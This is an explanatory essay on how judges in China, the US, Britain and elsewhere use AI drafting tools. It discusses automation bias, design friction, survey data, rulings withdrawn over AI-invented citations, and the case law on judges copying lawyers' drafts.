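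Summarising is also riskier than the course suggested. Because the judge supplies the document, a summary is less likely to contain an invented precedent than an answer to an open legal question. But a summary can leave things out, so training may have moved some judges from a task prone to commission errors to one prone to omission errors.

### Training instead of friction

The trial does not measure automation bias directly. Mehmood and colleagues describe no test in which judges received output the researchers knew was wrong. They also don't report how often JudgeGPT's answers were wrong or how often judges opened the footnotes. The appeal rate could have stayed steady because judges checked everything, or because they checked nothing and the tool was usually right.

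The trial suggests that training can change the tasks judges give to AI, which most friction isn't designed to do. An export restriction only stops a judge from pasting in the answer to a risky question, while a course can persuade her not to ask it. But a course cannot stop her from pasting in an unread draft six months later, when she is tired and has 30 cases waiting.

Training could also take less of judges' time than a review step. The lectures took nine hours, not counting homework. If a review step takes 20 minutes per draft, as in the invented example earlier, reviewing 27 drafts would take as long as the lectures. A judge who decides more than 100 cases a month could reach that number within weeks. The time saved depends on how long the training's effect lasts, and the trial provides no evidence on whether judges were still checking sources a year later.

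Training increased judges' use of the tool about fourfold, whereas design friction probably reduces it. A trained judge could miss a smaller share of the tool's errors but more of them in total, because she sees many more answers. A court that wants both speed and safety might combine training with a required review that makes judges open the source. A judge who has learned that language models invent cases has a better reason to read that source, though she might also feel that her training entitles her to skip it.

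The trial cannot show whether training or friction works better because every judge with access used essentially the same low-friction tool. Comparing the two would require four groups of judges, with training, friction, both or neither. The judges would work on mock case files, since planting errors in real ones could harm the people involved. Some AI drafts would cite an invented precedent and others would omit a party's argument. Researchers would count the errors judges missed and measure the time they spent, then repeat the test months later to see whether the effects faded. They would also have to track whether friction led judges to use other chatbots.

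## How judges use drafting tools in practice

In about a fifth of the prompts that Pakistani judges sent to JudgeGPT, the judge had apparently already decided what to say and wanted help with the text. Judges at a court in Shenzhen, China, also routinely decide first and then use AI to draft, and some American judges say they do too. Most of the evidence comes from observation, interviews and surveys, which give a fair idea of what judges do with the tools but little information about whether their rulings get better or worse.

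### Reasons on request in Shenzhen

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) examines a Shenzhen court that uses a large language model to write judicial opinions, arguably the first court to do so systematically. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment.

Liu and Li expect this pattern to last no matter how good the models become, because judges, not machines, are accountable for rulings. A judge who will be blamed for a wrong outcome has good reason to decide the outcome herself, but less reason to write the justification herself.

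This way of working makes some mistakes hard to notice. Suppose a judge decides that a tenant must leave, and the model writes that the landlord gave two months' notice when the letter in the file gave only one. The judge would probably have searched for mistakes in a draft that favoured the tenant, but because this one reaches the result she expected, she may take the false sentence as further proof that she was right. Liu and Li, quoted by Nielsen and colleagues, warn that the generated arguments always support the judge's initial decision, so she can easily overlook errors that fit it, even when checking is her responsibility.

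When a judge already believes a conclusion and a drafting tool gives her fluent reasons for it, confirmation bias and automation bias reinforce each other. In *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), an article in the University of Hong Kong magazine *HKU Bulletin*, Liu says "it's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want". He thinks this convenience might make judges reflect less.

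The Shenzhen routine is technically a form of decide-first ordering, and it stops the machine from anchoring the judge's initial decision. But because the tool writes reasons for whatever the judge decided, it never gives her a conflicting answer that could prompt her to look again. Suppose a judge decides 100 cases, each with two possible outcomes, and gets ten wrong. A tool that didn't know her decisions, got 80% of the cases right and made mistakes unrelated to hers would disagree with her in eight of the ten cases she got wrong and 18 of the 90 she got right. She would have 26 cases to reconsider, most of them false alarms, but eight would be chances to correct a mistake.

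Having a judge decide before she sees a tool's analysis works as a check only if she withholds her decision from the tool until the analysis is complete. Even then the benefit is uncertain, because in Agudo and colleagues' experiments a conflicting answer mostly made people less sure of correct judgments.

It is also unclear how strongly the Shenzhen routine reinforces judges' beliefs. Liu and Li ran an experiment with real judges and describe the evidence as mixed. Liu earlier found that delegating the writing of reasons reinforced bias, which supports their concern, but the judges in that experiment did not use a language model.

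Nielsen and colleagues go further and question whether a judge who doesn't draft her own opinion is really deciding the case. A Shenzhen judge could reply that she still revises the text and can change her mind as she does so. Researchers could test this by counting how often judges abandon their initial decision during revision. If they almost never do, the revision is probably closer to copy-editing than to reconsidering the case.

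Zheng (2026), in the South China Morning Post, reports a court's claim that judges in its city handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. The court credits its AI system with helping to achieve this increase, but comparing two years cannot separate the system's effect from changes in staffing or in the mix of cases. With about 250 working days in a year, each judge handles roughly three cases a day, which leaves little time to review drafts. Spending 20 minutes on each draft would take an hour a day.

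### Learned Hand

Several American courts are trying Learned Hand, the drafting program mentioned earlier, which takes its name from a celebrated judge. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, once clerked for a federal appeals court. According to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, the program combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That report and the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* describe three different uses:

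- In Los Angeles County, half a dozen civil judges received access. The tool can condense hundreds of pages of motions and draft tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions that the judge can still change after hearing the parties.
- In Riverside County, civil and probate attorneys mainly use it to draft research memos that help judges reach their decisions.
- The Michigan Supreme Court uses it to review applications for permission to appeal, in both civil and criminal cases.

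The harm from a missing argument could differ by court. In Riverside, a court attorney might notice the omission before the memo reaches the judge. In Los Angeles, the losing side can read the tentative ruling and object. In Michigan, if the tool overlooks an applicant's best argument and the court refuses to hear the appeal, there may never be a full ruling that would reveal the omission.

Learned Hand's Deep Verify feature checks every sentence of a generated order against the case law it cites, and links let the judge open the cited sources. "We don't just tell the judges to trust us," Klapper told the Los Angeles Times. These features should catch many invented precedents, but not omissions. A judge who knows the software has already verified each sentence may see less reason to open the links. The tool can also imitate a judge's style from samples of her writing, which may make her read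 the draft less critically.

Los Angeles court officials say judges are "required to review and edit the draft before adopting tentative rulings". The newspaper describes no software that enforces this, so it seems to be a rule for judges rather than friction built into the tool. The duty to edit is also a little odd, since a good draft may need no changes and a judge can comply by changing one word of a bad draft without reading it. Requiring judges to open the main authorities would be more useful and easier to verify.

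The officials also promised an independent review of AI-assisted orders before publication. This could be a stronger safeguard than anything in the software, depending on who does the review and how. A reviewer might spot a missing argument by reading the motions before the draft, since starting with the draft could anchor them on it, as may have happened to the judge.

### A draft on the desk before the judge decides

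Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, accepts that AI could save time on repetitive work but objects to judges seeing a proposed ruling before they have taken a position. He told the Los Angeles Times that such a ruling "greatly influences" a judge. A judge outside the pilot, who spoke anonymously, said that even if a judge doesn't adopt the AI's tentative decision, it becomes the reference point for the judge's later thinking.

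The anchoring experiments support this worry, as do Agudo and colleagues' results with wrong advice. But Hochman was talking about drafts by clerks and judicial assistants as well as by AI. If he is right, judges who receive a human assistant's recommendation before forming a view already have the problem. The case for treating AI differently would then rest on its speed, which could give proposed rulings to judges who until now have had to work out their own.

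Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge who is testing Learned Hand, describes using it in a way that avoids much of the difficulty. She told Daniel Wu of the Washington Post that she asks it which authorities control a legal question. Wu's article, *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, reports that she also drafts with it, but only after she has decided. The published accounts don't suggest that the program itself imposes this order.

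### What the pilots can measure

The company behind Learned Hand says it tests the tool for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported on the pilots in May 2026. Klapper argues that machines have an advantage over human judges because they can be tested this way. That is a fair point, but courts and the public can benefit from this advantage only if they see the results.

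The court's accounts of the pilot are not entirely consistent. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must edit drafts before adopting them, which suggests use in real cases. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the tool was tested on motions judges had already decided, not in live cases, and that the court was months or even years from implementing such a tool. The contract, worth about $314,000, also permits testing on live cases.

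Motions that judges have already decided are a sensible place to start testing a drafting tool, because a mistake can't hurt anyone. The court can compare the tool's drafts with the actual rulings and investigate the differences. This measures the quality of the drafts but not how much they would have influenced the judges, who ruled without seeing them. A pilot of this kind could therefore show high accuracy without detecting any automation bias.

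To measure that, the court could plant errors in the drafts and give them to judges who have never seen the motions, while a comparison group gets only the papers. The court has plenty of old motions to use, but it would need to find judges with time to take part.

The contract also covers some criminal matters, including motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after conviction. Two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues that the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence on the grounds of racial bias. One judge who heard the presentation feared that colleagues would get stuck on the tool's initial analysis. The court's executive officer and Klapper deny any plan to use the tool for these petitions, although the contract would allow it.

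These petitions would be a difficult test for source links, because a judge can use a link to confirm that a prosecutor used a certain word, but not to establish whether the word carried a racial meaning in that courtroom. Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a public defender who specialises in these cases, thinks judging such meanings is far beyond AI's abilities.

### How many American judges use AI?

The best-known estimate comes from the survey mentioned earlier, which researchers at Northwestern University ran with Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas. Of the 502 federal judges they sampled, 112 responded. More than 60% of respondents had used a popular AI tool in their judicial work, but Wu reports that only about 22% used AI daily or weekly.

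Only 22% of the judges surveyed responded, so the true share of the sample who had ever used AI could range from about 13%, if none of the 390 nonrespondents had, to about 91%, if all of them had. Both extremes are implausible, but the survey data can't show where the true figure lies between them. Judges who are curious about AI may have been more willing to respond, which would inflate the survey's figure. Others may have stayed silent because they use AI and would rather not discuss it, even anonymously, which would lower it.

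The Law360 headline *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* is too strong because "use" includes having tried a tool once. The 22% who use AI at least weekly amount to about 25 people.

Drafting with AI seems to be uncommon among the judges who responded. Law360 reports that 30% of those who use AI used it most often for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Less than 5% used it to make or inform decisions, to transcribe, or to edit and draft documents. If these figures all describe each judge's most frequent use, they don't count the occasional order drafted with AI by a judge who mostly uses it for research. They also don't count cases where an AI answer to a research question influenced a decision but the judge didn't consider that a use of AI in decision-making.

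Many judges may be using these tools without instruction. About 45% of the judges surveyed said that court administrators had provided no AI training, and about 16% weren't sure. When courts did offer training, three out of four judges attended. This suggests that a lack of courses is a bigger obstacle to training than a lack of interest, at least among judges who chose to answer a survey on AI.

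### Deciding first, with help

Wu also interviewed judges who adopted AI early. Jessner, Rodriguez and Christopher Patterson, the chief judge of a Florida trial court, all said they decide a case themselves and then use AI to help draft the ruling. This is similar to the Shenzhen pattern even though the legal system is very different, which gives some support to Liu and Li's claim that the pattern is typical. But three judges is a small sample, and enthusiasts describing their own habits to a newspaper probably give a flattering account.

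Patterson said that once he has a draft, "you can plus it up with relevant facts and additional case law". This makes a ruling more thorough, but it mostly adds support for a decision he has already made. An editor looking for reasons to doubt the draft would search for facts and cases that don't fit it.

The judges may also see AI output long before they decide. Rodriguez usually starts preparing for a hearing by having a tool build a timeline from the parties' filings and list their claims. In a hypothetical age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask for any statements that appear discriminatory. If the tool missed the most damaging remark in a long deposition, he could decide the case on incomplete evidence, even if he made the decision himself, as he says he does.

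Rodriguez had earlier run an unusually careful test of such a tool. In *Judging AI* (2025), he describes a voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He issued his findings on the relevant claims in the ordinary way before asking Merlin, a document-review program, to draft findings and conclusions on one of those claims, so that the program's draft could not influence his findings.

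Merlin used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, to write 1,685 summaries of the documents and then a 12-page answer based on them. Only two or three pages were relevant. The answer discussed parts of the law that were not at issue and parties who had already left the case, and its treatment of whether the plaintiffs were entitled to sue was too vague to be useful. Rodriguez could see these problems at once because he knew the case thoroughly. A judge who hoped to use the draft instead of learning the case would have been much less able to spot them.

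The draft also reached one correct conclusion for what may have been a bad reason. The two sides disagreed about which legal test applied, and Merlin used the same strict test as Rodriguez. Rodriguez suspected it did so only because the plaintiffs, who wanted that test, had filed more briefs. This is the kind of error Liu and Li worry about. A judge who had asked for a draft supporting her own decision would have had little reason to question a sentence that agreed with her.

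In the same experiment, when a summary seemed shallow, Rodriguez's staff used Merlin's source links to check the testimony and quickly found more detail. But the staff already had questions, and it is less clear that links would lead a reader who was satisfied with a summary to doubt it.

At the time, Rodriguez wrote that he would not use generative AI to draft orders that he filed. By 2026 he was sometimes doing so in areas of law he knew well. The tools had improved and he had gained experience with them, so the change may be reasonable. It also means a survey of judges' habits can go out of date within a year or so.

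### British judges on drafting and summaries

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) explore judges' reasons for using or avoiding AI in more detail in *Interacting with AI at Work*. They held three hour-long focus groups with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. Only one participant sat in the County Court, so the findings reflect the views of senior judges much more than those of judges with the heaviest load of routine cases.

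The Supreme Court judges were attached to writing their own judgments. One described still going to the cases and documents when writing, even if assistants had researched the law or prepared a chronology. An export restriction would change very little for such a judge. The participants saw a better case for AI drafting in high-volume courts, which are also where any added friction would take up the most time.

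Judges disagreed about which parts of a judgment a machine could safely write. One complained that three-quarters of a typical English judgment consists of facts, statutes, case law and the parties' arguments, and wanted AI to produce all of that, leaving the judge to add the decision. Others said that finding the facts is a trial judge's main job, because it can depend on who is telling the truth. On appeal the facts are usually settled, so setting them out is tedious work that a machine might do.

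One participant was certain that AI could save 10% of working time by summarising the paperwork and suggesting the right answer. Hochman fears this kind of early suggestion. Another participant hoped AI could counter confirmation bias when a judge searches through material, because "the AI doesn't know what you think the answer is". This is a good argument for a tool that works independently of the judge, but it doesn't apply to the Shenzhen routine, where the model receives the judge's decision before it writes anything.

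Experience had made several of the judges wary. One had asked an AI system about a familiar case and received a plausible answer that was the opposite of what the court had decided. Another had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise a group of documents, found it "very bad at that", and would not trust it to summarise anything unfamiliar. This is a serious limit, since judges least need summaries of documents they already know. Both complaints concern tools available by early 2025. Newer ones may do better, but judges will still struggle to assess a summary of something they haven't read.

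Some of the judges also worried about losing skills. One said that a judge browsing through case papers notices things that don't fit, which she would miss if she relied on AI's account of the documents. Another worried that junior judges who use AI to generate model answers would never learn to criticise them. If they are right, the harm from a convenient tool may appear only years later, so a court should not judge friction solely by the errors it catches in the short term. However, the focus groups recorded only the judges' fears and did not measure these effects.

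### Friction in the tools courts actually use

No court is publicly known to use a drafting tool that stops judges from copying its text into a ruling or makes them retype it. Courts publish little about their software, so such a tool may exist. Among the documented tools, Merlin lets users download its answers or copy and paste them, and the published description of JudgeGPT mentions no limit on copying. Judges such as Patterson value a draft because they can edit it instead of starting from scratch, and an export restriction would prevent that.

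How easily a court can add friction may depend on who builds its software. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025; an article on Brazil, China and the United States, not the Pakistani chatbot) describes Brazilian courts developing their own generative AI systems under strong central leadership. Judicial governance in the United States is fragmented, and courts there have built fewer tools of their own. A central body could add the same review step to court software across a whole country, whereas a single county court has to negotiate with a vendor whose other customers may want fewer steps.

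The nearest thing to an official design for friction comes from Shenzhen. Meng and Liu (2026), in *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, wrote a guide to AI agents in courts, meaning programs that plan and carry out a task in several steps. Liu also co-wrote the Shenzhen study, and the city's Intermediate People's Court helped to produce the guide. It warns against judges who simply order an agent to "generate the judgment" and skip the work of finding facts and applying the law. To prevent this, it calls for several restrictions:

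- The judge must explicitly decide what evidence to accept, what the facts are, how the law applies and who wins.
- The system must refuse to suggest a ruling or produce a conclusion at one click, and must intercept users who ask it to.
- A multi-step program must stop for human confirmation at every key decision point.
- The system must log everything the agent does.

These rules would add a good deal to the routine that Liu and Li observed. A judge who has to settle the evidence, the facts and the law separately leaves the model less room to invent a justification for her. She might also find that the facts she has accepted don't support the result she had in mind. Writing out the reasons is supposed to test a decision in this way.

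However, the guide does not require the tool to challenge the judge, so once she has confirmed each point, the model can still write text that agrees with all of them. She can also click to confirm a point without checking it, especially if she has three cases to handle that day. The guide sets out what developers and courts should do, but it doesn't show that Shenzhen's software already works this way.

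If the logs required by the rule also recorded when the judge opened each draft and when she confirmed each point, the court could measure how long she spent reviewing the draft, much as researchers did with Utah's search warrants.

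## Rulings withdrawn or criticised after machine errors

On 23 July 2025, two US federal judges each withdrew a ruling full of mistakes. Both later admitted, in reply to a senator's questions, that someone on their staff had used generative AI. In other cases, judges signed orders containing invented precedents that a lawyer had supplied. Few of these failures clearly involve a judge who trusted a machine directly, so they are limited evidence of automation bias among judges.

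### The CorMedix opinion

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion refusing a request by the drug company CorMedix to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit. The shareholders had accused the company of misleading them about its main product.

Three weeks later Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for the company, sent the court a list of errors in the opinion, but did not ask Neals to reconsider the result. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the opinion cited three earlier shareholder lawsuits as victories for the shareholders, when judges had dismissed all three. It also attributed quotations, such as "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive," to decisions that did not contain them. Lichtman also objected that the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had alleged they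 made, including a claim that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing".

All the errors the magazine describes favoured the shareholders. This would be expected if someone had asked a language model to support a decision already made, a risk that both Schlegel and Liu and Li warn about. But Lichtman represented the company and had no reason to point out errors that favoured it, so the pattern may only reflect which errors he looked for.

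The day after the letter, Neals removed the opinion from the docket, the court's public record of the case. Lawyers in another shareholder suit had already cited it as authority but agreed to withdraw the citation after their opponents pointed out some of the errors.

Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the office that administers the federal courts that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals had banned generative AI from research and drafting, but only verbally. Drafts in his chambers normally went through several rounds of review, including a check with citation software, but this early draft reached the docket before that review.

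He has since put the ban in writing and strengthened the review. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors objected to the ban because they think courts have more to gain from embracing the technology. A written ban is harder to misunderstand, but unclear rules were probably not the main problem, since the intern had also broken the law school's strict ban.

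In August, Neals issued a 60-page replacement that again refused to dismiss the case (*Levon v. CorMedix Inc*, Neals, 2025). In a footnote, he acknowledged having "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but he did not mention the errors or ChatGPT there. Chuck Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, complained that the replacement did not mention the withdrawn opinion, which is not quite accurate given the footnote.

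### The Mississippi restraining order

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July 2025 in a case that a teachers' union and others brought against state officials. Such an order is an emergency measure that applies until the court can consider the case more fully.

In his letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) listed four kinds of error. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the statute, made factual claims that the record did not support, and referred to declarations (written statements of evidence) from four people who appeared nowhere in the case.

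The defendants raised the errors within two days, and Wingate replaced the order on 23 July. He called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain them further. Grassley contrasted this with another case assigned to Wingate, in which a magistrate judge had required a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent authorities got into a brief.

Wingate (2025) gave more detail in his reply, explaining that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a generative AI tool, to compile public docket information for an early draft. Someone then posted that draft instead of a final one. Wingate said that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning, but the word still seems a poor description of citing evidence from people who had given none.

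Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft before he sees it. His staff also print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. The printouts prove that the cases exist and let the judge read them, but none of the four kinds of error on Grassley's list was an invented case. To catch the listed errors, the second clerk would have to compare the names, evidence and statutory quotations with their sources.

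Neals and Wingate describe the skipped review in almost identical sentences, so their letters may not be fully independent accounts. Neither judge explains who put the draft on the docket or whether he had read it first. If a judge read the draft and missed the errors, he trusted his staff too much, but if he never read it, the failure was in how his chambers released documents. In both chambers, the person known to have relied on AI was a junior member of staff, and Neals wrote that his intern had not disclosed using it.

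### Orders that lawyers drafted

*Shahid v. Esaam* (Court of Appeals of Georgia, 2025) arose from a divorce in which the husband had notified his wife of the proceedings by publication instead of having the papers delivered to her. She later asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that notice by publication was improper. The trial court refused in an order that relied on nonexistent cases.

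The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, apparently prepared that order, and Above the Law treats the case as an example of a judge rubber-stamping one side's draft. The appeal judges cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and imposed a financial penalty on Lynch. Appeal courts normally presume that a trial judge did the job properly, but according to Law360 Canada's *Is generative AI a threat to the integrity of the justice system?*, two fake cases were enough to overcome that presumption because the appeal court could not meaningfully review a decision that relied on them.

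The same thing happened in the murder case of Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years and asked for a new trial. Land (2026) recounts in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* that the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, filed a brief citing nonexistent cases and then largely prepared the trial court's order rejecting Payne's request. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the judge signed the order as drafted.

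When Georgia's Supreme Court heard Payne's appeal in March 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that the order had at least five citations to cases that did not exist, Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* reports. She replied that she did not believe the false citations had been in the order she prepared, and that someone had revised it. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports that the justices initially identified nine bad citations, and that Leslie later found 12 more and blamed her use of AI.

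In May the court suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months and cancelled the order. She had argued that the trial court's ruling was correct even without the false citations. It may have been, but the judge had signed reasons that nobody on his court seems to have checked.

These judges trusted counsel rather than a machine, and courts have separate law on copied judgments. A lawyer's draft could always be slanted, but it may now also cite cases that don't exist, and a judge who expects only slant may not think to check for these.

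The Supreme Court told the trial judge to issue a new order free of fake citations. A court summary quoted by RedState (2026) says the order must be one "not prepared by counsel for either party". This amounts to a strong form of design friction without software, because the trial court has to write the reasons itself.

### Rulings with unexplained citations

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported on a Quebec Superior Court judgment in a commercial fraud case worth more than $120 million. The defendants have appealed and allege that the judgment cites invented Supreme Court of Canada decisions. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* describes it as the first alleged case of problematic AI content in a Canadian court decision, but nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. The judge might have used a chatbot or copied the citations from someone who had. Quebec's courts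 adopted joint guidelines on generative AI in September 2026, as CFJC Today reports.

A similar dispute reached India's Supreme Court in May 2026. A company tribunal in Mumbai had opened insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, citing several Supreme Court judgments. Counsel for one of the firm's directors alleged that only two of those judgments could be verified. The Supreme Court ordered an affidavit listing the disputed citations, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material.

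The closest known example of a decision-maker relying directly on a machine involves an arbitrator, a private person the parties choose to settle their dispute. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in a dispute between a care-home association and a public health body. Sookman (2026) attributes the annulment to the arbitrator's use of generative AI in writing the reasons. The court held that parties who pick an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide.

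Arbitration Matters' *Québec* gives a narrower reading, in which the fatal problem was reliance on nonexistent authorities, not the use of AI as such. On either reading, the arbitrator seems to have made a commission error. But reliance on false citations does not show whether the arbitrator checked anything or how far the tool shaped the outcome.

### Which safeguards would have worked

An export restriction would probably have prevented none of the court errors whose origin is known. A court can disable copying in its own drafting tool, but the intern and the clerk used outside products, and the Georgia judges received finished orders from lawyers. Requiring people to retype AI text has the same weakness. A clerk who had to retype the Mississippi draft might have noticed that it listed a party who wasn't in the case, but this seems unlikely.

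Friction is more promising at the point where a ruling enters the docket, because every ruling passes through it, whoever wrote the text. Software could look up each citation there and search the cited decision for any quoted text, or a person could review the whole draft.

| Ruling | Source of the faulty text | Would a citation check have caught the errors? | What a human reviewer had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
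| CorMedix | Intern using ChatGPT | Quotations from cases, yes; reversed outcomes, probably not | Read how each cited case ended and check the defendants' statements |
| Mississippi order | Clerk using Perplexity | Mostly not | Compare the draft with the case file and the statute |
| *Shahid* | Apparently the husband's lawyer | Yes | Look up the cases |
| *Payne* | Prosecutor using AI | Nonexistent cases, yes; misused real cases, probably not | Read the cited cases |
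| Quebec fraud judgment | Unknown | Yes, if the allegation is right | Look up the cases |

Neals and Wingate already had both kinds of check, but neither draft went through them. Their chambers reviewed drafts by habit, and evidently nothing in the filing system enforced this. If the system had rejected any opinion without a recorded review, neither draft could have gone out by accident. Staff could still have recorded a review they had not done, as the quick approvals of Utah's search warrants suggest. Both judges also mention that their citation software now contains AI, so their clerks have to check its results.

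When lawyers draft an order, a court can require them to check its authorities before the judge sees it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". This saves the judge time, but it again relies on the person who made the mistake to catch it.

Requiring judges to decide before seeing the AI's output would not have helped with any of the false citations, because a judge can reach her own decision on the facts and then sign a draft that supports it with an invented precedent.

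### Why the known cases give no error rate

Charlotin's database listed 1,522 cases in late May 2026, and Vaquill AI (2026), a software vendor, reports 2,184 in October. Most of the cases concern filings by lawyers or self-represented litigants. Of the 100 entries at the top of the list on two dates in May, three name a judge as a user of AI and one names an arbitrator.

Even those labels can mislead. *Payne* is one of the three, although according to the published accounts the judge signed a prosecutor's draft. Another is *H.C. v. Contreras*, a California case that an appeal court reversed in May 2026. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge for that case and marks the use of AI as implied. A count of "judges who used AI" from the database would lump together judges who consulted a machine and judges who trusted somebody else's work.

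The database also depends on courts writing about the problem, and they have little reason to write about their own mistakes. Neals's replacement opinion has one footnote on the withdrawn draft, and Grassley complained that Wingate's corrected order did not mention the earlier version. The public learned how AI was involved mainly because lawyers objected, journalists took an interest and a senator asked. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it did not systematically track even the action judges take over suspect filings at the national level.

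The number of known cases is the product of three quantities:

Known cases = rulings written with AI help × share with a serious error × chance that someone notices and reports it

Nobody knows how many rulings have used AI, what share of those contain serious errors, or what share of the flawed rulings people report. Ten known cases could come from 1,000 rulings if 10% contained a serious error and people reported 10% of those, or from 100,000 rulings if both rates were 1%. A rising count might therefore mean that judges are using AI more, that the tools are getting worse, or that more lawyers are looking for errors.

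The chance of detection also depends on the kind of error. Anyone with a legal database can find out within minutes that a case doesn't exist, but they have to read a real case to find out that it was decided the other way. Plausible but mistaken reasoning is even harder to detect, since a reader may take it for an ordinary disagreement about the law. The known failures are therefore mostly invented citations, whether or not those are the most common or most harmful errors.

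Whether an error is noticed can also depend on who loses. CorMedix had a large law firm to check the opinion line by line, while a tenant without a lawyer might accept a false precedent because a judge had cited it. To estimate an error rate, a court would have to pick rulings at random, including ones nobody had complained about, and pay lawyers to check each against the full case file. It would need to do the same for rulings written without AI, because judges and clerks made mistakes before they used it.

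## Who answers for a ruling a machine helped to write

A judge who signs a ruling is legally responsible for it, whoever wrote the text. Courts settled this long before AI, in cases about judges who had copied from one side's lawyers. In the best-known cases, some appeal courts criticised the copying, but none overturned a ruling because of it. Most new rules on AI also leave responsibility with the judge, but only some require a specific step, such as recording that a tool helped to write a ruling.

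### When judges copied from lawyers

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). A trial judge had found that a city refused to hire a woman because of her sex. He issued a memorandum with his main findings and told her lawyer to write a more detailed version. An appeals court thought findings produced this way deserved closer scrutiny. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that even if a judge adopts word for word the findings of fact that one side wrote, they count as the court's own, and an appeals court can overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.

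The extract in LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) shows that the justices had particular reasons to trust this judge. He had given the lawyer a framework for her draft, the city had replied to the draft at length, and his final findings differed considerably from it.

An English judge copied far more in *Crinion v. IG Markets*, a case about a father and son's trading debts. According to Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013), about 94% of the judgment's wording came from closing arguments that the winning side's lawyer had supplied in electronic form. The judge also kept the headings. The Court of Appeal called this "thoroughly bad practice" but dismissed the appeal, with some hesitation, because the judge's reasons were clear enough and he had done the essential part of his job.

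English judges may still borrow heavily from a lawyer's text if they acknowledge it. According to the New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), they must also make clear that they fully considered the opposing arguments and used their own judgment.

The third case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013), about a baby who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons from the family's written arguments without saying so. An appeal court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court held that the copying did not justify one. Canadian courts presume that a judge has acted with integrity, so the losing side had to show that the copying would convince a reasonable and informed observer that the judge had not considered the case independently and impartially.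 This judge had rejected some of the family's arguments and changed the damages they asked for, which suggested that he had thought about the case.

He had also held five defendants liable, and the Supreme Court upheld his decision against only one of them. There is no evidence that the copying caused his mistakes, but a ruling can evidently pass the test for a fair process and still be mostly wrong.

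Other cases in LLRX's collection show that American appeal courts have sometimes been stricter. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County*, a federal appeals court distinguished findings of fact from a judicial opinion and refused to condone a judge who had copied nearly all of one side's proposed opinion. In *Clifford v. Klein*, Maine's highest court set aside a judgment because the judge had asked the winner's lawyer to write it but had not explained why that side had won.

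In *Andre v. Bendix*, a judge copied 54 of the 55 pages of a brief, including its spelling mistakes. He had also made about 94 changes, so the appeal judges were certain he had read it, but they still ordered a new trial because his findings were inadequate. Edits are therefore decent evidence that a judge has read a draft, but requiring her to edit an AI draft does not establish that she considered what was missing from it.

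### How far the old cases fit machine text

*Clifford* is the closest match to a judge's use of a drafting tool. A judge who types "draft a ruling denying the motion" gives the program a result without reasons, much as the Maine judge did with the lawyer. A judge who first sets out her findings and her reading of the law is closer to the judge in *Anderson*, who also had the other side's reply to the draft. A court could give the parties a similar chance to respond by showing them a tentative ruling before the hearing, as some California courts do.

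One complaint about judges who copy from a lawyer's brief is that the brief was written to favour a client. That complaint is weaker when the text comes from a drafting tool, which has no client. But the tool's draft can favour whatever conclusion the judge's prompt implied, and she may be less suspicious of it than of a brief because it reads like neutral analysis.

Machine text is also much harder to trace. The father and son in *Crinion* could calculate that 94% of the judgment was unoriginal because they had the lawyer's submissions to compare it with, but nobody files a chatbot's answer with the court. If the losing side must rebut a presumption that the judge thought for herself, it will nearly always fail when the only evidence is a private chat.

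Appeal courts defer to a trial judge's findings of fact partly because the judge watched the witnesses and they did not. That reason is weak if a program wrote the findings from a transcript and the judge changed little. An appeal court could reasonably examine such findings more closely, but it would first have to know how the judge produced them.

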